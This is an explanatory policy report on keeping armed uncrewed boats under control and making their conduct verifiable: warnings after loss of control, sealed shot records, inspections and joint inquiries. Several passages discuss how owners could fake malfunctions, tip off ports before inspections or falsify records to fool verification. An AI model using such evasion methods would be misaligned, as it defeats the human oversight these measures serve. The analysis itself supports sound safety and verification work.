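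## Warning a rival when control is lost and proving the act was not ordered

An owner that loses control of an armed boat will often know before its rival does, because it has lost contact with the boat or the boat has failed to stop when ordered. A prompt warning may keep the rival from mistaking the boat for an attacker. If the boat has already fired, the owner also has to show that nobody ordered the shot, and proving that can take months.

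### Cold War hotlines and accident notices

During the Cuban missile crisis, officials in Washington needed almost twelve hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's long messages. The hotline that followed in 1963 used teleprinters instead of telephones, so there was a written record and translators had time to work.

The hotline's first serious use came on 5 June 1967, when the Six-Day War broke out and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, wrote to President Lyndon Johnson. Robert McNamara, then US defence secretary, later recalled learning that morning that the line ended in the Pentagon, so his staff had to connect it to the White House. Three days later Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, USS *Liberty*, and killed 34 people. Israel called the attack a mistake. American carriers sent aircraft towards the ship, and Soviet forces nearby could have thought the United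 States was joining the war. Johnson told Kosygin over the hotline that the aircraft were going only to investigate, and Kosygin passed this on to Egypt.

Washington and Moscow made such warnings mandatory in a September 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents. Each side promised to maintain and improve its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Each also had to tell the other immediately about any unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear detonation and a risk of war. The same applied to unidentified objects on its missile-warning screens if they created such a risk. The side whose weapon was involved had to make every effort to render it harmless or destroy it. A similar rule for armed boats would require an owner to sink any of its boats that it could not stop.

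The Soviet Union gave such a warning in October 1986, after an explosion in a missile tube crippled its submarine K-219 in the Atlantic, north-east of Bermuda. Mikhail Gorbachev informed President Reagan the next day, and Moscow said there was no danger of a nuclear explosion or an accidental launch. The submarine sank two days later. American forces could watch much of this themselves, which made the message easier to believe.

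In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in each capital. Their staff work around the clock, exchanging notices of missile launches and other arms control data in fixed formats. US Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner had wanted the centres to help manage crises, but the governments settled for routine notices. This routine is still useful in a crisis, because the staff on duty have already filled in the same forms hundreds of times.

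A notice can still fail to reach the people who need it. In January 1995 Russian radar crews mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile, and aides activated President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. Norway had told the Russian foreign ministry about the launch weeks earlier, but the information had not reached the radar crews.

The two militaries went further around New Year 2000, when they feared that date errors might make computers report missiles that did not exist. From late December to mid-January, about 20 Russian officers sat beside Americans at an air force base in Colorado, monitoring American launch data, with telephone lines to Moscow. No false alarm occurred. When Russia fired short-range missiles at Chechnya on New Year's Eve, officers from both countries saw the launches together. Russia had suspended the preparations for several months in 1999 over NATO's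 bombing of Yugoslavia. In June 2000 the two presidents agreed to set up a permanent joint centre, but it never opened.

Two navies could copy this for a few weeks at a time, during large exercises. Each would seat officers in the other's coastal operations room, where they would see the positions of the armed boats and hear at once if one stopped responding. The visitors would learn something about patrol patterns, so the hosts would probably not want them there all year.

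### What a useful message contains

A warning that says only "We have lost control of a boat" gives the rival's captains almost nothing they can act on. The example warning below is for a boat that has stopped responding at night in the disputed strait.

| What the owner reports | Example | How the rival can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Which craft | Armed boat 27, grey, 12 metres long, showing two red lights | Patrols can distinguish it from the owner's other boats. |
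| Last position, course, speed and time | 14 nautical miles north of the line at 02:10, heading south at 12 knots | Commanders know they have about 70 minutes before it can reach the line at that speed. |
| Remaining range | Fuel for about 90 nautical miles | They can draw the outer limit of the danger and warn ports inside it. |
| Weapons aboard | Two missiles with a range of 8 km; weapon lock not confirmed | Crews know how far away to stay. |
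| What the sender is doing | Repeating the stop command; two crewed vessels following; all similar boats returning to port | The rival does not mistake the recovery for reinforcements. |
| Whether the rival may destroy it | Yes, on either side of the line, without asking again | A captain can shoot without fear of starting a war. |

The first message should leave out the cause, because the owner rarely knows it yet. If an early guess turns out to be wrong, the rival will also doubt the reported position and fuel level.

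Permission to destroy the boat helps the rival deal with it and also makes the warning more credible. A government using "loss of control" as cover for an attack would not want the rival to sink the boat on its way in, while a government that has really lost control gives up little by agreeing. The signal is weaker for cheap drones, since an attacker may not mind losing a few. CNAS notes that a state might deliberately provoke an uncrewed craft to see how its software or operators react. A state could also pretend to lose control of a drone to see how quickly the rival's air defences respond.

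The rival might also abuse the permission by jamming the boat's link, waiting for the warning and then legitimately sinking a boat that had nothing else wrong with it. The two sides could limit the permission to craft that come within a stated distance of the rival's vessels or coast.

Both governments also need to know that the message is genuine. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), the record of a workshop run by OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, warns that people may soon be talking to interactive deepfakes, which imitate a person in live conversation. A third party that wanted a war could fake an admiral's voice to claim that control of a boat had been lost, or to withdraw a real warning. Governments could prevent most such fraud by signing each message with keys exchanged in advance, as owners can already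 sign commands to their boats.

### Minutes for a message, seconds for a fight

Suppose the owner's watch officers take two minutes to decide that a drone is really lost, and five more to get an admiral's approval. Translating and sending the warning takes three minutes, and the rival's headquarters needs another five to reach its patrols. That makes 15 minutes, which would be quick for two governments that distrust each other. A drone flying at 150 km/h has meanwhile covered 37.5 kilometres in a direction nobody knows. The area it could be in is

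π × 37.5² ≈ 4,400 km²

If the message took five minutes, the search area would be about 490 km². The area grows with the square of the time, so a warning that arrives in a third of the time leaves a search area a ninth as large.

Once shooting is possible, even a five-minute wait for a message is far too long. A missile travelling at 300 metres a second crosses ten kilometres in 33 seconds, and two boats that return fire automatically could finish fighting within a minute. A message cannot stop the first exchange of fire, although it may stop the next one. Commanders will also be reluctant to wait for a message. CNAS argues that in missile warfare at sea, a smaller navy can become the larger one within minutes by firing a surprise first salvo.

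The two sides therefore have to settle several things before anything goes wrong:

- **Who may send and receive.** A duty officer on each side can issue or accept a warning without a minister's permission.
- **What the craft itself signals.** The collision rules for ships already provide two red lights, one above the other, for a vessel that cannot manoeuvre properly, and American air traffic control has a transponder code for a drone that has lost its link. Shugart's proposed lost-control signal would do the same job for military craft, without waiting for a headquarters to notice the problem.
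- **What nearby crews do.** They move away and hold fire unless the craft comes within an agreed distance, where they may destroy it.
- **What happens after shots.** Both sides pull their armed uncrewed craft back by a fixed distance for, say, 24 hours, before anyone has established who fired first.

The pull-back is probably the most valuable of these, because states can do it without agreeing on the facts. But a state that seized a reef an hour before the shooting would gain a quiet day to fortify it, so the rule should cover crewed reinforcements too.

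A signal from the boat also has limits, because a damaged computer may not switch on the red lights and an attacker could switch them on to get close. Crews should keep away from a boat showing the lights and never treat them as grounds for letting it approach.

### Why calls go unanswered

American officials have repeatedly struggled to get Chinese officials to take their calls in a crisis. They had trouble reaching Chinese counterparts in the first hours after the EP-3 collision in 2001. Kurt Campbell, the White House's coordinator for Asia, complained in 2021 that the hotline had rung for hours in an empty room. China cancelled several military talks in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, the Chinese military refused a call from Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin.

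Shoker and colleagues collect several explanations for that refusal. Some researchers thought the Chinese military sees such contacts as a disadvantage because they normalise increasingly brazen behaviour by the other side. Another pointed to officers' fear of being blamed for a mistake or of bringing bad news to the leadership. CNAS suggests that Beijing may also have been withholding a reward.

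These explanations call for different remedies. An officer who fears blame may accept a written notice if standing orders tell him to log it and pass it on, because he then has no decision to make. If Beijing is withholding contact to gain leverage, better procedures will not get it to answer. The owner of a lost boat should then send the warning anyway, by every available route, including open radio to the nearest vessels. A message that gives the boat's position, its remaining fuel and permission to shoot it is useful even if nobody replies.

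Military contacts between the US and China resumed in late 2023 but soon proved fragile. Robertson (2024), in *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*, called the minister's refusal in November 2024 the first breakdown in a year.

By late 2026 the US and Chinese militaries were talking regularly. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the two governments agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026) "as soon as possible" (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). They were still negotiating it in mid-November. *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (Церковный, 2026), a Russian summary of a *South China Morning Post* story, attributes the slow progress to disagreements within the US administration, which would mean that Beijing was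 not the only obstacle.

Meanwhile, lower-level meetings went ahead. A working group on crisis communication held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026). Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026) reports that the officials discussed additional channels and faster ways to communicate. From 18 to 20 November, officers met in Shanghai for the yearly talks on safety at sea and reviewed how the two sides had applied their existing rules for encounters, according to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026).

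The September summit also produced a separate channel for AI incidents. The official statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) do not define an incident or mention weapons. Participants in Shoker's workshop also could not settle what should count as an incident. If an armed boat strayed, the two governments would have to decide which channel to use. Unless they settled this beforehand, each could expect the other to call on a different one.

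Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Because the pledge is limited to "major" operations, it probably doesn't cover a single shot by a patrol boat. It could also make a malfunction harder to explain, because a rival that believes the pledge may assume that a human approved the shot.

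### India's missile, March 2022

On the evening of 9 March 2022, an Indian BrahMos supersonic cruise missile flew into Pakistan and crashed near Mian Channu. It carried no warhead and hurt nobody, but it damaged property. Pakistan's air force said it detected the missile over India at 6:43 p.m. and that the missile hit the ground at 6:50.

India did not warn Pakistan, although the two armies' operations chiefs had a hotline. Pakistan's military announced the crash on the evening of 10 March. India acknowledged the launch only on 11 March, calling the incident deeply regrettable and blaming a technical malfunction during routine maintenance.

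India and Pakistan had no agreement that clearly covered the case. A 2005 agreement requires notice of ballistic missile tests, but the BrahMos is a cruise missile. A 2007 agreement covers accidents with nuclear weapons. The seven-minute flight also left little time for a warning. But India could have called at 6:55 to tell Pakistan that the missile was unarmed and that no more were coming, which Pakistani commanders badly needed to know.

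Bloomberg reported the following week, citing unnamed officials, that Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile back but held off because something seemed wrong. In public, Pakistan's government did not accept the Indian account. It asked why India had not informed it immediately, whether the missile could destroy itself and whether India's armed forces or some rogue element had been handling it. The national security adviser, Moeed Yusuf, wanted an investigation into whether the launch was inadvertent or "something more intentional". The US State Department said it saw no sign that the launch was anything but an accident.

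Pakistan proposed a joint inquiry, but India conducted its own. In August 2022 the Indian air force announced that three officers had departed from standard procedures and that the government had dismissed them. This changed the official cause from a technical fault to human error. Pakistan called the findings unsatisfactory and again asked for a joint inquiry.

The restraint owed a lot to luck. There was only one missile, it carried no warhead and landed in a quiet place, and the two countries were not in a military crisis at the time. Restraint would have been less likely if the missile had killed people in a city during a border clash and two days of silence had followed.

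### Drones over Poland, September 2025

During a large attack on Ukraine on the night of 9 to 10 September 2025, about 20 Russian drones entered Polish airspace over roughly seven hours. Polish F-16s and Dutch F-35s shot down three or four. Many of the rest were cheap decoys without warheads, and some came down deep inside Poland.

The only reported warning came from Belarus, Russia's ally. Its chief of the general staff, Pavel Muraveiko, said that drones had lost their way because of jamming and that Belarus had shot some of them down. He said that between 11 p.m. and 4 a.m. its officers had told Poland and Lithuania about unidentified aircraft approaching. Poland's top general, Wiesław Kukuła, confirmed that Poland had received the warning and said it had helped. He found it surprising, given how tense the Polish-Belarusian border was.

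Russia gave no known warning. Its defence ministry said later on 10 September that it had planned no strikes on targets in Poland and that the drones it had used had a range of no more than 700 kilometres. It also said it was willing to consult with Poland's defence ministry. When President Trump suggested the next day that the incursion could have been a mistake, Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, replied that it was not. NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, called Russia's conduct reckless whether or not it was intentional.

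The Belarusian warning helped Poland's air defences but hardly affected Poland's judgment of Russia's intentions. Belarus could report where the drones were, but not what the people who had programmed them intended. Belarus also had its own motive for giving the warning, since it would not have wanted NATO to think it was taking part in an attack.

The number of drones is weaker evidence of intent than it seems, because one strong jammer can mislead twenty drones at once, even though twenty independent navigation failures in one night would be extraordinary. The routes stored in the drones would be stronger evidence. A programmed waypoint in Poland would rule out jamming as the cause, whereas twenty routes ending in Ukraine would support the Belarusian account.

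Polish officials initially said a drone had damaged a house in the village of Wyryki, but it later emerged that a missile from a Polish F-16 had probably caused the damage. An injured state may be honestly mistaken about what hit it, which is a reason to keep the wreckage and let others examine it.

### Sealing a record of every shot

Records made before and during a shot are worth more than explanations given afterwards. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, proposed a way to make such records hard to falsify while keeping their contents secret. They wrote for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scientists and other scholars that wants a ban on autonomous weapons. The scheme works like this:

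1. The operator's console saves what the operator saw, the commands, and a video of the operator's hands on the controls. It also saves identity codes from physical keys held by the operator and the responsible commander.
2. A "glass box" on the console, so called because anyone may inspect its design, computes a hash of this record and adds the time. The owner keeps the record itself.
3. The console sends the hash and the time to a second glass box on the weapon. That box separately detects the shot and stores its time, with a hash of the weapon's own data.
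4. Inspectors from an international body regularly collect the hashes and check that the boxes still work.
5. After a disputed attack, the owner produces the record, and the inspectors check it against the hash.

An order has to come before the shot it causes, so the time the console records for the order must be earlier than the time the weapon records for the shot.

Gubrud and Altmann designed the scheme to prove that a human ordered a strike. The owner of the boat in the strait has to prove that no one did, which is harder because a missing record is ambiguous. A complete record is good evidence that someone gave an order, but a missing one could mean either that no one did or that an officer used a console the owner never registered.

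| What really happened | What the sealed records would show | What a suspicious rival could still believe |
|---|---|---|
| A commander ordered the shot. | An order from a registered console, followed by the shot | Little else, if the owner hands over the record |
| A sensor or the software failed. | A shot with no order before it, and sensor data that the software misread | An order came through a hidden console, or someone programmed the "failure" beforehand. |
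| A third party took over the boat. | Commands that no registered console sent, or a sudden jump in the navigation data | The owner staged the intrusion. |
| The boat followed its programmed rules. | A shot with no order, and settings that allowed it | The owner intended exactly this result. |

The owner can narrow these gaps. If the weapon's box records every signal that reaches the firing circuit, an order from a hidden console also leaves a trace. If each record includes the hash of the one before, nobody can remove or insert a record without breaking the chain. The owner should also deposit hashes at fixed times, because a government that deposits them only after a shot has time to falsify the records first.

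Gubrud and Altmann admit that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command. Jamming can stop the console's hash from reaching the boat. The box may sink with the boat, so it should float free and transmit its position, as an aircraft's emergency beacon does. The scheme was only a sketch, and the international body that would collect the hashes does not exist.

Recordings have corrected official accounts before. In July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed 290 people. Crew members reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, but data tapes from the ship's Aegis combat system showed that it was climbing. Shoker and colleagues also describe the commander of a nearby American ship, who had correctly concluded that the aircraft was civilian but said nothing because he thought the *Vincennes* had better technology. The tapes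 supported the American claim of a mistake, but they could not show what the captain believed, and Iran continued to call the attack deliberate.

### Examining the wreckage

A rival does not have to rely entirely on the owner's records if it can recover the weapon. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, argues that checks on autonomous weapons should concentrate on what happens in combat and afterwards. Investigators would look for:

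- flight logs, altitude data, images and video in the weapon's memory;
- a radio receiver, since a drone that apparently could not receive commands probably acted on its own;
- chips built for AI, the clue that Mittelsteadt would have inspectors look for before any attack;
- reactions faster than a human could manage, or groups too large for people to steer.

Intercepted orders and published doctrine can also provide evidence. Kallenborn expects useful clues rather than certainty. Military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves, and investigators have no reference copies of the drones' software to compare with what they recover. Self-deactivation, which protects a rival from a stray drone, can therefore also destroy the evidence that the drone was stray.

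These checks may show that a weapon selected its own target, but they reveal much less about whether anyone ordered the attack. A commander can deliberately launch an autonomous weapon, and an operator can fire a remotely piloted one by mistake. Even the question of whether a weapon selected its own target can remain unresolved for years. In 2021 a United Nations report said that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had hunted down retreating soldiers in Libya. A senior Turkish defence official denied that anyone had used the drones in this way, but accepted that Turkish systems could have the technology.

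### Joint inquiries and false malfunctions

An inquiry persuades more people if both sides take part. In October 1904 Russian warships on their way to fight Japan fired at night on British fishing boats near the Dogger Bank in the North Sea, mistaking them for Japanese torpedo boats. Two fishermen died at the scene. Britain prepared for war, but the two governments gave the case to a commission of five admirals, one each from Britain, Russia, the United States, France and Austria-Hungary. In February 1905 it found that there had been no torpedo boats and that the firing was unjustified, but took care not to discredit the Russian admiral's abilities or humanity. Russia paid £66,000 in compensation.

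A software failure could closely resemble this case, with a sensor making the mistake instead of a nervous lookout. Britain did not have to take Russia's word for what had happened, and the commission's wording let Russia accept the findings without disgrace. By contrast, the 2010 investigation into the sinking of the South Korean corvette *Cheonan* did not produce findings that both sides accepted. Experts from South Korea and four friendly countries concluded that a North Korean torpedo had sunk the ship, killing 46 sailors. North Korea denied responsibility and offered to send its own inspectors, but South Korea refused, and China never endorsed the findings. Two rivals with autonomous fleets would do well to name a commission's members and agree on access to wreckage and records while relations are calm.

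The weapon's owner may not want the truth to come out. When Iranian forces shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran in January 2020, killing 176 people, Iran blamed a technical fault in the aircraft for three days before admitting that it had fired the missiles. Autonomous weapons make this kind of excuse easier, because a malfunction is always plausible and the owner controls the software that holds the proof. A state could sink one of its rival's patrol boats each year, apologise each time for a malfunction, and gradually push the rival out of a strait.

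Governments can reduce the reward for this by attaching the same consequences to every unlawful shot, whatever its cause. The owner would have to pay compensation, open its records to the commission and withdraw all boats of that type until it found the fault. An owner that believes its boat malfunctioned has its own reason to withdraw the others, because identical boats carry the same fault. If it keeps the other thirty-nine at sea, the rival has reason to worry, because the owner either does not believe its own explanation or is willing to let the accident happen again.

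A published failure rate also limits how often an owner can plausibly blame a malfunction. Suppose the owner says that its boats fire without authority on no more than one patrol in 1,000. If that is true and failures are independent, the chance of three or more in 100 patrols is at most about 1 in 6,600. After a third "malfunction" in that period, the rival can conclude that the failures share a cause, that the published rate was wrong or that at least one of the shots was deliberate. Any of these would give it good grounds to demand that the boats leave the strait.

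## Combining measures and judging whether to believe them

An owner that offered every measure available would give away secrets and tie up its fleet without reassuring its rival much more, so it has to choose. Suppose a state operates 20 armed uncrewed boats about 15 nautical miles off a rival's coast, just outside territorial waters, to watch the rival's navy. Each boat carries two missiles with a range of eight kilometres. A reasonable package for these boats has six parts:

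- Armed boats stay at least 20 nautical miles from the coast, show their hull numbers and broadcast their positions.
- A sealed hardware lock in the firing circuit opens only when an officer ashore releases it, and closes after two minutes without contact.
- Twice a year, the rival's officers attend trials of the stop command and the lock, and choose the boats and the moment.
- Once a month, neutral inspectors arrive unannounced, draw five boats by lot and check their locks.
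- If the owner loses control of a boat, its duty officer reports the boat's position and permits the rival to sink it.
- The boats keep sealed records of every shot, and a joint commission, whose members the two governments name in advance, investigates any incident.

The distance and the lock support each other. A boat that loses contact at the 20-mile line and heads for the coast at 40 knots covers about 2.5 kilometres before its weapon locks. It is then still more than 26 kilometres out of range of anything ashore. But it could hit patrol vessels farther out, so the rival still needs evidence that the lock works.

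The package leaves the targeting software secret, because inspectors can check the lock without seeing it. The package also gives no assurance about how the boats will behave in a war.

### Three steps and what they cost

In his 2024 report for CNAS, Shugart recommends starting with a unilateral declaration, then negotiating minimal additions to the two sides' existing accords, and only then pursuing a fuller agreement. He considered measures that could take effect over roughly five to fifteen years.

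The owner of the 20 boats can declare the distance, the markings and the warning procedure within weeks, at almost no financial cost. It mainly loses its view of the harbour. A small boat's radar can detect a typical warship only within about 15 nautical miles, so after moving the boats back, the owner needs aircraft or satellites to watch ships leave port.

The owner gets nothing in return for this, and critics at home will call it a concession. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) answers a similar complaint about the United States reassuring its rivals over powerful AI. It argues that a state should show restraint for its own benefit, because a frightened rival might attack first.

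At a panel transcribed in CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Role of Confidence-Building Measures* (2021), Kerstin Vignard of UNIDIR argued that governments that insist on waiting until a rival can verify every promise will be waiting for years. Horowitz added that the Biological Weapons Convention has no verification system but created a norm he considers important, although he thinks the gap may have made violations more likely. The Soviet Union joined that treaty and secretly built a huge biological weapons programme. This is a good reason to begin with promises that rivals can check using coastal radar.

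The second step extends existing rules for encounters at sea to the boats. The two navies agree on a radio frequency for calling a boat, a signal for one that is out of control, and the conditions for sinking it. This mainly takes officers' time, but Shugart warns that negotiating such measures can use up trust, and that violating one of them can undermine the others. His scheme allows the owner to suspend the measures at any time, but promising 30 days' notice before suspending them would reassure its rival more.

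The lock, trials, inspections and sealed records need a fuller agreement, because foreign officers and neutral inspectors have to enter the owner's port. In peacetime the burden is modest. If each monthly inspection keeps five boats in port for two days, it takes up 10 of the fleet's roughly 600 boat-days that month, or less than 2 percent. The burden is much greater at the start of a war. At two days per lock, one shipyard needs 40 days to remove the locks from the whole fleet, and until then an enemy can use jamming to disarm any boat that still has its lock.

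The two governments should not wait for the Geneva talks to produce the fuller agreement. Jurist attributes the lack of a treaty mandate in November to opposition from both the United States and Russia. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia rejected the word "negotiate" in the final report.

### Which measures a bluffer would avoid

Before the rival looks at any test results, it can work out what each part of the package would cost an owner that was bluffing. In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), CSET describes four kinds of costly signal and gives examples from AI:

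- **Tying hands** means making a public commitment that will cost the government something if it backs down, such as a promise to test its AI models.
- **Sunk costs** are costs the government accepts from the start, such as large investments in test facilities.
- **Installment costs** continue into the future, as with sustained verification of AI systems.
- **Reducible costs** fall due at once, but the government can offset them over time by how it acts. Examples are investments in AI models that people can interpret more easily, and alternative designs for AI-enabled systems.

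The table applies these categories to the 20 boats, and adds a new test range that the owner might also build.

| Measure | Kind of cost | Would a bluffer accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| Public promise to stay 20 miles out | Tying hands | Yes, until it wants to break the promise. Radar would then expose the breach. |
| New test range | Sunk | Yes. A state planning an attack also wants boats that work. |
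| Hardware lock | Reducible | Reluctantly. An honest owner gets some of the cost back in fewer accidents and hijackings, while an attacker has to remove the locks first. |
| Trials that the rival helps design | Tying hands | Only if it is confident of passing, because a failure would be embarrassing. |
| Monthly surprise inspections | Installment | Not for long, since each visit is another chance of discovery. |
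| Permission to sink a stray boat | Tying hands | Only if it can afford to lose the boats it sends. |
| Sealed records and a joint commission | Installment | Probably, if it thinks it can falsify the records. |

Spending money is therefore a poor signal unless a dishonest state would be less willing to spend it. A test range shows that the owner takes engineering seriously, which matters if the rival mainly fears malfunctions, but it doesn't show what orders the owner will give the boats.

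Patell and Guest raise two problems with costly signals that also apply to the boats, although they write about much more powerful AI. First, a promise is credible only if breaking it would do an aggressive state more harm than good. A government that expects to win control of a strait may accept some damage to its reputation. Its voters may not punish it either, since the promise was to a foreign rival and breaking it seemed to help the country. Second, most formal models of signalling assume a state's intentions stay the same, but leaders change and so do their aims. A rival should therefore value the monthly inspections more than a pledge by a leader who faces an election in the spring.

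An owner can also send signals it did not intend. CSET notes that matching messages from government and industry can make a commitment more credible, but companies may see the costs differently from governments. For example, the boats' manufacturer might advertise to foreign buyers that its product "fights on when the link is gone" while the foreign ministry promises the opposite, and the rival's intelligence service would certainly read the advertisement.

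CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* adds that governments must decide whether to reveal a capability, how, and through which channels. For the lock, a private technical briefing to the rival's navy may work better than a televised demonstration, because the officers can ask questions and neither government has to worry about how it looks to the public.

### How much each result should change the rival's mind

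Suppose the rival initially sees a 50 percent chance that the fleet is controllable, and the owner then invites the rival to a staged demonstration. A controllable fleet would pass 95 percent of the time, but an uncontrollable one would still pass 60 percent of the time, because the owner picks the boats and rehearses. All the percentages in this example are illustrative, since nobody has published such rates for a real fleet.

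Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance that a controllable fleet passes ÷ chance that an uncontrollable fleet passes)

For the demonstration, the ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.60, or about 1.58. Odds of 1.58 to 1 correspond to a belief of 1.58 ÷ 2.58, or about 61 percent. Even an impressive demonstration at sea should therefore make the rival only slightly more confident.

If a controllable fleet passes a surprise inspection 90 percent of the time and an uncontrollable one passes 10 percent of the time, a pass is nine times as likely from the controllable fleet. A rival who initially thought there was a 50 percent chance that the fleet was controllable should raise that to 90 percent after a pass. The controllable fleet does slightly worse than in the demonstration because honest crews also make mistakes when nobody has warned them. But the inspection is far more informative because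 the uncontrollable fleet does much worse.

If the two results are independent, the rival can multiply the ratios. That gives odds of 14.25 to 1, or about 93 percent.

A failed demonstration would change the rival's confidence much more than a successful one, which gives owners good reason to rehearse. If a controllable fleet fails 5 percent of the time and an uncontrollable one fails 40 percent of the time, a rival who is 50 percent confident that the fleet is controllable would drop to about 11 percent after a failure, but rise only to about 61 percent after a success.

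The starting belief also matters a great deal.

| Belief before the tests | After passing the demonstration | After passing the inspection | After passing both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 50% | 61% |
| 50% | 61% | 90% | 93% |
| 80% | 86% | 97% | 98% |

After both tests, a deeply suspicious rival that started at 10 percent confidence is as confident as a neutral rival was after the demonstration alone. Two advisers can reason correctly from the same results and still disagree because they started with different beliefs, so they should write those beliefs down before the inspection.

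How confident the rival needs to be depends on what it is deciding. Suppose it is deciding whether to take its coastal missile batteries off alert, and standing down wrongly would do it 12 times as much harm as staying on alert needlessly. It should stand down only if the odds that the fleet is controllable are better than 12 to 1. The inspection alone gives only 9 to 1, but the two tests together give about 14 to 1. Much lower odds are enough when a mistake would do less harm, such as when the rival is deciding whether to wait ten minutes for an explanation after a boat strays. Patell and Guest similarly argue that reassurance doesn't have to make a rival certain, and that it may be enough to keep the rival's fear below the level at which it would attack first.

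### Why two passes may count as one

The figure of 93 percent is correct only if an uncontrollable fleet that has passed the inspection is no more likely than any other uncontrollable fleet to pass the demonstration, which is usually false. An uncontrollable fleet that gets past surprise inspectors probably has a fault that appears only in rare conditions, or an owner that is good at hiding things, and either would also help it pass a rehearsed demonstration. If such fleets pass the demonstration 95 percent of the time, just like controllable ones, the demonstration adds no information and the rival's belief stays at 90 percent.

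Repeated demonstrations have the same weakness. Five independent passes would raise even odds to about 91 percent, slightly higher than one surprise inspection would. But if the owner rehearses the same manoeuvre with the same boats, the fifth pass adds little evidence beyond the first.

Somebody can also tip off the port before a surprise inspection, and the rival may never find out. If the owner has advance warning one time in four, and an uncontrollable fleet then passes as often as a controllable one, the uncontrollable fleet's overall pass rate rises from 10 to 30 percent. A rival that started with 50 percent confidence that the fleet was controllable should then be only 75 percent confident after a clean result.

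The example also assumes that the whole fleet has the problem. If only one of the 20 boats has it, inspectors who pick five at random will miss that boat three times in four. Such a fleet passes about 70 percent of the time, so a pass raises the rival's confidence that every boat is sound from 50 percent to only about 56 percent.

Evidence also goes out of date. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance each month that a software update or a new commander makes a controllable fleet uncontrollable. A rival that starts out 93 percent confident that the fleet is controllable should be only about 68 percent confident after six months without further checks.

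The rival can reduce these problems by combining evidence that could be wrong for different reasons. Its own radar tracks don't depend on the owner's honesty, and an inspection of the lock doesn't depend on the weather during a trial. Three reports from the same naval laboratory add much less than three independent reports would, because the same mistake or bias could affect them all.

### Whether trust or verification comes first

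The package assumes, as Western governments tend to, that inspections will build trust. CNAS, drawing on *China's Approach to Arms Control Verification* (Zhao 2022), reports that China tends to see mutual trust as a precondition for cooperating on verification, and to think that verification favours the stronger side. Some Chinese experts believe the United States misused arms control inspections to gain an opening into Soviet society. Britain also feared exposing weakness when it opposed inspections between the world wars.

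China's State Council Information Office wrote in *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025) that nuclear transparency should be voluntary and help build mutual trust, and that openness about intentions and policies currently matters most. On military AI, it wrote that weapons systems must be under human control to prevent unauthorised actions, but the passage does not explain how another state could check this. Mokry (2026), in *China's Expanding Arms Control Agenda and East Asian Security*, concludes that Beijing prefers flexibility and shaping norms to binding commitments and verification.

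However, China does accept inspectors in some settings. By the end of 2024 it had received 701 inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which it says is more than any other member. But 508 were at civilian industrial sites, which are less sensitive than a naval base. The inspectors also came from an international organisation, and according to CNAS, China prefers multilateral verification to arrangements between two states.

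If the rival in the example were China, the two states could start by exchanging written doctrine and agreeing on warnings. Mokry expects more progress on norms and risk management than on formal arms reductions, and recommends crisis channels, incident prevention and notice of major military activities. If China were the owner, its rival should propose an international inspection team and offer equal access to its own boats. An American demand to board Chinese boats as proof of good faith would probably fail.

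A government that waits for trust before allowing any checks gives its rival little reason to trust it, while one that demands intrusive checks at the start may confirm the rival's suspicion that the inspectors are spies. Starting with claims that each side can verify from its own territory partly avoids this problem because neither side has to admit inspectors.

### What happens in a crisis or a war

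The package of measures may fail just when the rival needs it. India and China had several agreements to reduce tension on their border, yet their troops fought deadly clashes there from 2020. Shugart thinks the agreements may still have saved lives, because restrictions on weapons led the soldiers to fight with fists and clubs. But both sides now regularly violate the agreements, and some Indians consider them almost meaningless.

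The owner of the 20 boats can't rule out the same outcome, but it needs 40 days to remove the locks, which would give the rival some warning even if the owner broke its promise to give notice. The rival should still plan for the possibility that the owner stops complying overnight and orders the boats to sea with their locks on.

War is a harder problem because boats that can keep fighting after losing contact with their commanders have an advantage. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) describes how early twentieth-century limits on bombing cities, like those on submarines, broke down once states found them hard to follow in combat. CNAS argues that fear of enemy reprisal is what restrains armed forces in the heat of war, and that international disapproval does little.

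For the boats, a wartime limit has some chance of holding only if the rival could retaliate in kind and doing so would leave both sides worse off. For example, two navies might both refrain from sending unrecallable boats into crowded harbours because each has a harbour to protect. A limit on jam-resistant autonomy in open water is much less likely to hold, since each side would lose battles by observing it and it would protect few civilians. The package therefore includes no promises about war.

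### Whether reassurance spreads the weapons

Campaigners for a ban object that if rivals accept 20 boats as safe and well controlled, the owner will find it easier to build 200, and other states will follow. CNAS considers large-scale use of lethal autonomous weapons at sea and in the air probably inevitable, so it prefers confidence-building measures to attempts at a ban. A campaigner could reply that such forecasts make large-scale use more likely.

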